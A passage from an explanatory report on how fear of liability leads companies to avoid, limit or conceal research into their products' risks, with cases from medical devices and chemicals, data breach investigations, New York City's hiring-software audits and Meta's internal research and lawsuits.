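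Animal studies showed no such relationship with lawsuits, which puzzled Wagner. She suggests that her data may have been too rough, or that lawyers may bring cases mainly where there is already strong evidence about people. If the second explanation is right, a manufacturer had less reason to fear a routine animal test than a large study of its customers. Fear of lawsuits would then better explain why population studies were missing than why most chemicals also lacked cheap laboratory tests.

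### What companies did when they suspected a problem

Court records give more detail about a few manufacturers. A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the uterus. Eight months after sales began, Robins started a two-year study of the device in baboons. One animal in a group of eight died, and three in a group of ten suffered a perforated uterus. The company never gave doctors the results. Nearly three years after sales began, the device's project coordinator wrote that it was about time to collect data on how the uterus affected the device.

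Employees also worried that the device's string could carry bacteria into the uterus. A staff scientist examined 303 used strings and found defects in 268. Robins did not disclose what he found, and his superior later swore that the company had kept no written record of the examinations or their results.

Johnson & Johnson investigated less. Between 1975 and 1980 it received 150 complaints of more serious problems from tampon users. When a customer cooperated, the company checked whether the remaining tampons in the box met its manufacturing specifications, but it did not study whether tampons could contribute to infection. Government scientists began investigating toxic shock syndrome in 1980 and linked it to tampons. Their second study identified the bacterium responsible in three to four weeks.

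Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, had a study of similar implants in four dogs. The dogs seemed well after six months, but after two years there was inflammation that indicated an immune reaction. Dow Corning withheld the results for several years and then released them without the unfavorable findings. In 1994 a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages against the company, partly because it had concealed research.

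These histories show companies putting off obvious studies and hiding bad results. They are weaker evidence of motive, because a company that wants to keep selling a profitable product has reason to avoid bad news even if nobody can sue it. The sample is also unusual, because it consists of cases in which plaintiffs obtained the documents and won. A company completely protected by its ignorance would leave no trial record, so it would be missing from the sample.

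Wagner thinks other manufacturers learned the wrong lesson from these cases, because the companies that suffered most publicly had adverse research in their files. Some may have responded by writing less down. She cites a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article about document destruction, which reported that companies also needed to teach employees which documents never to create.

### The studies companies had not reported

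Wagner considered whether manufacturers were doing a good deal of testing and keeping the results private. She thought this unlikely to be widespread, given what had happened to companies whose private research came out. But an EPA amnesty earlier in the decade had shown that the chemical industry held far more research than it had reported.

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. It does not require the company to look for such information. The models of Matthews and Postlewaite and of Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a duty to disclose without a duty to investigate can make research less attractive.

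By 1991 the agency had found that some companies were not complying. These companies had learned of tumours or birth defects in animals, weighed the findings against other evidence and decided for themselves that the risk was not substantial. The agency held that they should have considered reporting such results immediately. Companies replied that high fines discouraged them from reviewing old studies to see what they should have reported.

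In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), EPA offered companies a one-time settlement. A company that searched its files and handed over unreported studies would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million. EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join. It had planned to end the programme that October, but in a later notice EPA (1991) allowed extra time for companies with many records to review. The programme did not close until May 1996.

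According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, 123 companies took part in the amnesty and submitted about 10,500 reports. EPA received 16,063 reports in total from 1977 to June 2005. Companies therefore submitted about 200 a year outside the amnesty, and at that rate 10,500 reports would have taken about five decades.

Companies had carried out and recorded this research without disclosing it, so Wagner's figures overstate how much research was missing, though it is hard to work out by how much. If each submission had concerned a different chemical within the untested 80 per cent, the submissions would have covered about 27 per cent of those chemicals. The real share must have been lower, because many submissions probably concerned the same chemicals or ones that outsiders had already studied.

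On the other hand, the law required companies to submit only worrying results, not studies that found nothing wrong. If one study in three produced a reportable result, 10,500 submissions would imply about 31,500 studies in company files. The amnesty also covered only companies that chose to join.

The number of submissions is a poor measure of how many serious dangers companies had hidden. A company paid $6,000 per study up to a limit of $1 million, so after 167 studies it could submit more at no extra charge. If it left out a study that the agency later judged reportable, it faced the ordinary fines. Companies with large archives therefore had good reason to include doubtful cases. Some companies may also have failed to report studies earlier because they misread the law, as the agency suggested.

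The amnesty is better evidence that companies failed to disclose research than that they avoided doing it. Companies came forward when EPA combined a limited fine with a threat, even though the amnesty did not protect them from private lawsuits and the public could see any submission that was not confidential. EPA says that many companies reported taking action in response to the data they submitted, including further studies of toxicity or exposure.

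Even with the amnesty, the public record had large gaps. *Toxic Ignorance*, a 1997 report by the Environmental Defense Fund that *Beyond Tort* cites, estimated that it lacked basic test results for nearly 75 per cent of the chemicals sold in the largest volumes. Like Wagner's figures, that estimate cannot show how much of the gap existed because nobody had done the research.

### Making untested companies disprove causation

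If requiring proof of causation protects companies that don't know their products' risks, one remedy is to drop the requirement for companies that failed to test. The law professor Margaret Berger proposed this in 1997, the same year as Wagner's article. Pierce summarises Berger's and Wagner's proposals and argues against both in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998).

Under Berger's rule, a plaintiff would have to show that she was exposed to a substance, that she had an injury of a type it might cause, and that the company had not adequately tested it or warned about it. The company could avoid liability only by proving that the substance did not cause her injury. Berger would also have made managers, directors and shareholders personally liable, to give them a reason to find out about their products' risks.

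Wagner's version was similar, but the only question was whether the company had done a minimum of testing. It would also give immunity from suit to a manufacturer that completed a comprehensive set of tests and found its product safe.

Berger's rule would give the cosmetics company a strong incentive to test. Suppose 10 million people use its wrinkle cream, and 10 in every 100,000 would develop a certain disease whether or not they used it. About 1,000 users will become ill even if the cream is harmless. If the company had not tested the cream, all of them might win their lawsuits. If they each won $1 million, the company would owe $1 billion, far more than the cost of almost any study. In terms of Dana's model, the company could no longer save money by relying on the low probability that an illness would be attributed to its product.

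Pierce objected that the rule would make companies pay for illnesses they had nothing to do with. His example is a man with cancer who drank orange juice and coffee every morning. Both contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals. On one measure of relative risk, each drink scored 20 times as high as Alar, a chemical that was used on apples and had caused a public scare. The juice and coffee companies could not prove that their products were harmless to this man, so they would have to persuade a jury that they had tested enough.

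Pierce doubted that juries could judge how much testing was enough. Tests ranged from a laboratory screening for less than $10,000 to the programme needed for a new drug, which by one estimate cost $231 million, including some other research. Many courts had found a company's testing inadequate even when it had satisfied the Food and Drug Administration. Pierce feared that companies would withdraw useful products rather than risk such a finding. He accepted that Wagner had documented how liability deters testing, but thought it impossible to know how much harm this did.

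A published list of required tests would answer much of Pierce's objection, because a company would know when it had done enough testing. But someone would have to write a list for each type of product, and the EPA's record under the 1976 law was not encouraging.

The US Supreme Court moved in the opposite direction in *General Electric v. Joiner* (December 1997), allowing trial judges to exclude experts whose opinions on causation rested on animal studies or on studies of people only loosely connected to the case. Berger later worked with Aaron Twerski on a narrower proposal for drugs, under which patients who could not prove causation could recover damages for losing the chance to make an informed choice. Bernstein (2005) criticised that proposal too, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'*.

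### Liability and research spending

Economists have had more success measuring how liability affects research spending in general. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturing firms with different expected liability costs. At low to moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more research and more new products. At very high levels, the effect was negative. For a firm with average liability costs, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15 per cent.

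The increase was mainly in research on products rather than manufacturing processes. Viscusi and Moore link this to the growing number of lawsuits over defective designs. As the rival claim predicts, a company that expects such suits has a reason to look for a safer design.

Firms with high and low liability costs differ in other ways, though, and inventive firms may attract more lawsuits because they sell unfamiliar products. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) looked back on this work and an earlier study with Moore and said that it remained difficult to separate cause and effect. He was fairly hostile to liability because he thought that courts treated new technologies harshly and that very large awards discouraged innovation. The 1993 results can be read as more favorable to liability for firms that do not face such awards.

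Companies' own accounts suggest that liability has a modest effect. In a 1988 survey of 250 companies, 19 per cent said they had made products safer in anticipation of liability and 13 per cent said they had redesigned products. Wagner points out that such low figures could mean either that liability has little influence or that many companies can reliably avoid it.

### Medical devices

Research on medical devices has a stronger design because it follows changes in legal exposure. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) linked patents for medical instruments to the states where the inventors lived, then compared patenting from 1985 to 2005 in states with and without laws that limited malpractice damages. If liability mainly discourages invention, patents should have increased after states capped damages.

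Medical device patents fell by about 14 per cent after states capped malpractice damages. The reduction was largest in medical fields where doctors were most likely to face a malpractice claim. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear being sued want equipment that prevents injuries, as anaesthesiologists wanted monitors in the 1980s. A cap on damages makes that equipment less valuable to doctors, so inventors develop less of it. According to a Cato Institute summary of the study, this "defensive adoption" outweighed, on average, the chilling effect of liability on invention.

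The caps limited claims against doctors and hospitals, so the study provides little evidence of how device makers respond to the threat of lawsuits against themselves. The laws reduced the number of patents of middling quality but did not seem to change the number of the highest or lowest quality.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examined a sudden increase in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers, the plastics used in medical implants. It compared changes in affected and unaffected technologies and found that the increased risk sharply reduced innovation in implants but did not significantly change the suppliers' own patenting of polymers.

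The two results are compatible if implants are a small part of a polymer supplier's business. The supplier can stop selling to implant makers and keep developing plastics for other customers, while an implant maker that loses its material may have to abandon a design. Liability for one company can therefore reduce innovation at another. Because the supplier can leave the market, it doesn't need to stay ignorant of the risk.

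### What patents and research budgets miss

None of these studies counted investigations of risk. Research budgets cover work on new features and cost reduction as well as safety. Suppose a manufacturer spends $100 million a year on research, including $2 million on toxicology. After its liability costs rise, it spends more on redesigning products with well-known hazards and halves its toxicology budget to avoid discovering new ones. If its total research spending reaches $115 million, economists will record a 15 per cent increase, even though the company has begun to avoid learning about unknown risks.

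Patents are less closely tied to investigation. A company can patent a new valve but not the discovery that its old one fails after ten years. Such a discovery may lead to more patents if the company looks for a replacement, or fewer if it abandons the product.

Wagner's data on the 43 chemicals allow a rough check of whether patenting tracks safety research. The number of patents that mentioned a chemical was typically ten to a thousand times the number of toxicity studies on it, and the correlation between patents and long-term animal studies was only 0.09. Wagner used these figures to argue that companies invested in new uses for chemicals without investing in their safety. The low correlation also means that, for these chemicals, a change in patenting would be almost useless as a measure of a change in safety research.

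The statistical work is most useful for showing that the amount and source of liability matter. Moderate liability can be associated with more research and extreme liability with less, and the threat of lawsuits against doctors can have the opposite effect from the threat of lawsuits against suppliers. Economists would need records of safety tests to learn whether liability affects firms' investigation of product risks in the same way.

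### Drug trials during pregnancy

A study can expose a drug company to liability directly, by injuring someone, as well as through the evidence it produces. A trial in pregnant women, for example, might injure a participant or her child. Companies usually leave pregnant women out of trials, so doctors often have to prescribe drugs in pregnancy with little evidence about their effects or the right dose.

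The drug Bendectin left the market in 1983 after many families sued, although scientists came to agree that it was at most a weak cause of birth defects. Manufacturers could conclude from the litigation that a drug used in pregnancy would attract lawsuits whether or not it was dangerous.

In 2024 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, compared companies' and researchers' concerns about liability with the legal cases they could find. Their report, *Advancing Clinical Research with Pregnant and Lactating Populations*, found little evidence that including pregnant or breastfeeding women in trials had led to liability, even though fear of liability was a common reason for leaving them out.

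A small number of cases does not prove the risk is small. Few trials have included pregnant women, so few trials could have injured them, and companies may settle claims without a published decision. A company may also worry more about one catastrophic result than about the average trial. The report is stronger evidence that companies' fear is based on little experience than that it is wrong.

The report also examined whether a company creates a different legal risk by not studying a drug. If pregnant women take the drug after it goes on sale, leaving them out of trials shifts injuries from a small, closely watched group to a much larger one. Suppose a drug causes birth defects in one pregnancy in 20. A trial that gives it to 200 pregnant women would injure about 10 children and probably reveal the danger. If the company runs no trial and 50,000 pregnant women take the drug, about 2,500 children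 would be injured.

A company that did not look for a risk may have to explain why. DES, a hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. In *Bichler v. Eli Lilly*, which New York's highest court decided in 1982, a jury had found that Lilly and other manufacturers wrongfully sold DES for this use without first testing it on pregnant mice, and that those tests would have alerted them to the danger.

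A company today can reduce this risk by stating on the label that it lacks adequate data on use in pregnancy. Such a warning may help it in court, so the company has less reason to run the trial. The warning would help less if the company already had signs of danger from animal studies or patients' reports and had chosen not to investigate them.

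## Data breaches and hiring software, 2015–2025

Most research on the chilling effect has had to infer it from studies that companies did not run. Two software cases provide more direct evidence. Lawyers often direct the investigation when hackers break into a company's computers, and many have told researchers what they stop investigators from writing down. New York City required employers to publish audits of their hiring software, and researchers counted how many did.

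### Why lawyers run breach investigations

After a data breach, a company usually hires a forensic firm to work out how the hackers got in and what they took. If customers sue, they will ask for the firm's report in discovery. The company might be able to withhold it under two rules. Attorney-client privilege can cover a consultant who is helping a lawyer give legal advice, and work-product protection covers documents prepared because the company reasonably expects a lawsuit. Both are easier to claim if a lawyer hires the forensic firm and supervises its work.

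Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018, according to a figure cited in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). Insurers helped make this normal. After an incident, a company with cyber insurance calls a hotline, often answered by a law firm, which recommends a forensic firm from the insurer's approved list. These lists also include law firms, and *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that four firms held 38 per cent of the law-firm places. A forensic firm that annoys one of these four can lose much of its future work.

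The lawyers' confidence in privilege fell after a case against Capital One. In 2019 the bank discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of 100 million customers. The next day it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report explained which defences had failed and what the bank should fix. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the threat of a lawsuit. The court also noted that Mandiant already worked for the bank and that dozens of technical employees had received the report.

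In 2021, two courts ordered firms to hand over reports on their data breaches. In the case against the law firm Clark Hill, the court took the report's security recommendations as a sign that the firm had wanted technical expertise rather than legal advice. In the case against Rutter's, the court weighed the investigators' work alongside IT staff against the company. Other companies, including Experian and Marriott, protected their investigations from disclosure, so lawyers could not easily predict how a court would rule.

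These rulings penalised much of what makes an investigation useful. A company has a better claim to keep the findings secret if it hires investigators who do not know its network, asks them for no recommendations and shows very few employees what they found.

### What investigators could not write down

Both papers draw on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022, with 28 lawyers, 20 incident-response specialists, 16 people in insurance and five others, including regulators. Schwarcz and colleagues report that none of the 23 lawyers they asked about their advice always encouraged a final written report. About half normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One lawyer estimated that 75 per cent of cases produced a report before the Capital One ruling and fewer than 25 per cent did afterwards. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

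Lawyers who did want a report often edited it closely. One banned adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Recommendations worried lawyers most because, if an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, the victims of the next attack may be able to show that one of the other six would have prevented it.

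Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when a company had been well defended than when the findings were embarrassing or a lawsuit was likely, so the worst failures tended to be the least documented. Anyone who studied the surviving reports would get too favorable a picture of corporate security.

Lawyers also restricted who could learn the findings. Inside the company, they usually confined strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Technical employees would join a call to explain their systems, and then the lawyers would ask them to leave. Insurers paid for many investigations but almost never received anything in writing. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a report in fewer than 5 per cent of claims. Auditors and many regulators got only answers over the phone.

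Some outsiders could demand more information. One lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because his clients could not risk a bad relationship with it. A state insurance regulator could usually get information from breached insurers by threatening their licences. After a theft of card data, the payment card industry's rules require a certified investigator, who must share the findings with the industry's standards council.

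### The investigations still took place

A company can hardly avoid investigating after hackers break in. It has to get them out, restore its systems and find out whose data they took, since state law may require it to notify those people. Fear of lawsuits therefore interfered less with investigating breaches than with recording and disclosing the findings.

It also made some investigations slower or narrower. A newly hired forensic firm has to learn the client's network while the attack may still be going on. Investigators complained that some evidence could disappear while they waited for lawyers to relay their questions, and they were wary of suggesting tests the lawyers had not requested. One said that the Capital One and Rutter's rulings had made clients "scared to have a good investigation".

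The missing reports caused problems later. When employees who had heard the advice left, their successors had nothing to consult. IT managers could not use an outside expert's report to argue for a bigger budget. One investigator pointed out that he could not read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client that needed to block them. Insurers lost the chance to learn which defences worked. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter lacked real data and used personal judgement to rebuild the company's model for pricing that risk.

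The lawyers disputed some of this. Most did not think companies were less likely to follow spoken advice, and some said forensic firms' written recommendations were boilerplate or an attempt to sell more services. Neither paper measured whether companies without reports suffered more breaches afterwards. Woods and colleagues did not trust their interviewees to isolate such effects, partly because each profession had an interest in not blaming itself. The interviews are much better evidence of what lawyers did, since the lawyers were describing their own instructions.

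### Security testing before a breach

A company is freer to skip testing its defences before an attack than after one. Tests done before an attack also have less legal protection, because courts usually treat them as ordinary business. The health insurer Premera, for example, could not use privilege to withhold its 2013 and 2014 technology audits, although it had put lawyers in charge of them. If fear of legal discovery stops companies from investigating, it should do so before an attack.

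Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this danger was more theoretical than real. One lawyer reasoned that a test was very unlikely to find the exact weakness that hackers later used, and that better security was worth the risk. But some lawyers worried that clients would test less, or be less frank about the results. Several softened the reports, and one told the testers to leave a terrible result in draft.

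The economic models predict something similar. Hackers can reveal a weakness whether or not the company has tested for it, and the company bears much of the cost of an attack, so it has a reason to look for weaknesses even if nobody sues. But the researchers did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, who could have rejected a test before any outside lawyer or consultant heard of it.

The fear of lawsuits after a breach may also have been excessive. Most incidents don't lead to a lawsuit, and few suits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that law firms specialising in breaches stress privilege partly because it keeps them in charge.

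They propose protecting every breach investigation, whether or not a lawyer runs it, and letting the company share the findings with insurers and regulators without losing the protection. Congress created a similar protection for hospitals in 2005. In return, companies would have to disclose standardised evidence about the breach, which victims could use in court. The protection would not cover tests done before a breach, because companies showed little sign of avoiding them and victims might need the results to prove carelessness. Schwarcz and Wolff later extended their argument to AI.

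### A duty to publish

New York City tried to make employers investigate their hiring software and disclose the results. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias, and they must post the results online. They must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

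The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination that warrants further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low. But the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or a rejected applicant could then use the audit against the employer.

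Employers also have a lot of control over whether the law covers them. It applies if they rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how they describe their decisions.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each site, searching as if they were applying for a job. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted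 an audit.

This does not mean that the other employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It does not know about the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has done an audit and withheld the results to reduce its legal risk.
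- It tells applicants about the tool by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

"Null Compliance: NYC Local Law 144 and the Challenges of Algorithm Accountability" uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted no bias audit and an outsider cannot tell whether it broke the law or the law does not cover it. These cases are hard to use as evidence that liability deters investigation, because they mix employers that never investigated with employers that investigated and kept quiet.

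Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, so some documents were hard to find. Another said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

There is also some evidence that employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit the law required and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

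Fear of a discrimination case would explain this behaviour. The city could fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for one continuing violation, or $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. Their example does not support this very well, because the case settled for $365,000 and concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, not the kind of statistical gap these audits measure.

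But employers had little reason to expect the maximum fine. The city relied on complaints to find violations, and the researchers knew of no complaints. If an employer put its chance of a $547,500 fine at 1 per cent, its expected fine for hiding an audit would be $5,475. Publishing the audit would cost more than that if it raised the chance of a $365,000 settlement by more than 1.5 percentage points.

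The study cannot show how many employers reasoned this way. Its sample over-represented employers that hire Cornell graduates, and it took place only a few months after the law came into force. There was also no count of private audits from before the law. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits, many of which would probably not exist without the law. The duty to publish may therefore have increased auditing overall while giving employers with doubtful tools a reason not to audit them.

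### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

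The difference suggests that some of the silence Wright and colleagues could not interpret was noncompliance, though 32 companies are too few to estimate how much. The city agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit, according to 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Employers that disclosed nothing were therefore harder to catch than those that made mistakes publicly. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

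### Secrecy and publication compared

Companies that suffered data breaches could hope to keep their findings secret, while employers in New York had to publish the results of audits of their hiring software. Both adapted to the legal test they faced. Breached companies made their investigations look like legal work, which meant keeping the results from the people who could have used them. Employers could avoid the audit by saying that a person, not the software, made the hiring decision. Some may really have reduced the software's role, which could be good if the software was biased.

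New York required both research and disclosure, the combination Polinsky and Shavell favoured, but could not tell which employers had to comply. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, so that employers could not avoid an audit by changing how they describe their use of the score. They also propose collecting the audits in one place.

An employer would still have reason to fear the result of an audit. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal safe harbour protects employers that publish one. Broad protection would encourage publication, but it could take away a claim that rejected applicants have now. A narrower rule, closer to what Schwarcz and colleagues propose for data breaches, would keep the audit out of evidence but let applicants obtain the hiring records behind it. Even then, applicants who saw a published ratio of 0.7 would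 know which employer's records to request.

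## Social media companies, 2014–2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented example of a firm closing, narrowing or restricting research into harm from its own products. For years it employed social scientists to study its users and sometimes published their findings. According to leaks, court filings and former employees' testimony, the company later tightened its control over this work. Much of the evidence comes from people who were suing Meta, and the company disputes important parts of it.

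### The mood experiment and Project Mercury

In June 2014, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment on nearly 700,000 Facebook users. For a week in 2012, the company had shown some users fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words.

Despite the tiny effect, the public reacted fiercely because Facebook had not told these users they were in an experiment. The journal published a note of concern about consent, and Facebook tightened its internal review of research later that year. The episode gave the company a reason to publish less research, apart from the risk of lawsuits.

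Facebook kept studying its users' well-being. In 2020 it worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by school districts that are suing Meta. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that the districts allege the company then called off further work and did not publish the results. They also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

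According to the filing, people inside Meta disagreed about the study's results. The official internal view was that the "existing media narrative" about Facebook had tainted them. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another employee compared keeping quiet to what tobacco companies had done. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said in 2025 that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

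The objection to the method has some merit, because people who give up Facebook after reading that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and so report that they do. But that is a reason to run a better study rather than to stop. Meta did take part in a stronger test of the same question before the 2020 election, when academic economists working with the company ran larger experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The results, published in 2025, again showed small improvements in mood. Project Mercury is therefore weak evidence that Meta refused to investigate this risk, and better evidence that it failed to disclose what it found, since the findings became public only through a lawsuit five years later.

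### Haugen's leak and tighter control

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Haugen became a prominent whistleblower. In October 2021 the company also restricted some internal discussion groups on platform safety that had been open to most employees.

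Two former Meta virtual reality researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta's lawyers had screened, changed or blocked research into the risks to children, who can meet adult strangers in virtual reality. Meta rejected the allegations and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That is about one a week, so the division had not stopped investigating. But the figure does not show how many proposals Meta turned down, or what, if anything, its lawyers removed from the studies it approved.

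In a federal case in August 2026, Meta tried to stop Sattizahn from testifying at trial that its in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all of this testimony, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which privilege does not protect. She also doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram. The parties settled five days later, so no court has ruled on whether Sattizahn's testimony, which Meta disputes, is true.

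### What lawyers told Meta's researchers

The most direct evidence that fear of liability affected Meta's research comes from four documents dated between November 2022 and July 2023, in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. Meta gave them to the District of Columbia, which was suing it, and then took them back on the ground that they were privileged. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand them over again. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes their contents:

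- In two of the documents, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it.
- One concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- One described legal advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which the researchers had planned to give to executives.

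The documents are therefore evidence of lawyers discouraging both investigation and recording.

Privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud, and this court extends that exception to similar misconduct. Williams applied the exception because she found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice to obscure its potential liability. She did not decide whether it had done so. She rejected a separate argument that Meta had lost its privilege in October 2021, when an executive publicly denied that the company had commissioned research and then buried it.

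Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. The company also said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, describes both rulings. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees involved and found that the research still existed in versions from before and after the advice. The state court in Los Angeles held that advice about the direction of future research, or about whether to publish it, stays privileged unless the company destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

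In July 2026 the District of Columbia's highest court left Williams's orders in place without deciding whether she was right. It asked only whether the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

These courts disagreed about whether the advice was improper. There was less dispute about whether the lawyers gave it, and Williams noted that Meta had not challenged the truth of what the researchers wrote. It remains unclear how often the researchers followed the advice, and whether Meta abandoned any study because of it.

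The Chamber and NetChoice defend such advice as routine. They write that lawyers regularly review employees' drafts for wording that an opponent could exploit, and they cite a 2023 guide for in-house lawyers on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell". If they are right, Meta may have done nothing unusual, but fear of lawsuits is also affecting what many other companies write down. Lawyers who run data breach investigations described doing much the same thing.

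The Los Angeles ruling also makes it hard for outsiders to detect cancelled research. A study that a lawyer advises against before anyone starts it leaves no draft, and the ruling keeps the lawyer's advice secret. If a lawyer instead has a finding removed, an earlier draft may survive for a court to compare with the final version.

### The verdicts and the settlement

Meta lost two jury trials in the same week in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found it had broken the state's consumer protection law by failing to protect minors from sexual predators and by misleading the public about safety. The jury ordered it to pay $375 million (Harvard Gazette, *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*). In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or running their platforms. It awarded $3 million to a 20-year-old woman who said addiction to social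 media had worsened her mental health, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta's back-to-back courtroom losses*). Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

Internal research was central to both trials. Eberly writes in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that jurors saw emails, presentations, survey results and research findings, which plaintiffs used to show what the company had known. But juries do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can say how much the research added to the other evidence.

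A company's knowledge counts against it differently in the two cases. In a claim that a company misled the public, the state can compare what the company knew with what it said, without proving that Instagram made any particular teenager ill. A company can reduce this risk by knowing less, but also by publishing its findings or making fewer reassuring statements. A company that avoided studying an obvious danger could still lose a negligence case.

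The Los Angeles award was small for Meta, but thousands of similar claims were pending. If 3,000 of them each led to $6 million in damages, the total would be $18 billion. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, cautioned in a Harvard Gazette interview that the plaintiffs' lawyers had probably chosen an especially strong case to try first. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal. Cohen expected them to argue that a 1996 law protecting websites from liability for what their users post should have blocked the claim.

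The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that the company put growth first and that its own studies had documented harmful experiences among teenagers, according to *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General*, a page from Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents people suing social media companies. Meta agreed to settle on 26 August, in the trial's second week. It will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Spread evenly, the maximum is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The judge quickly approved the deal.

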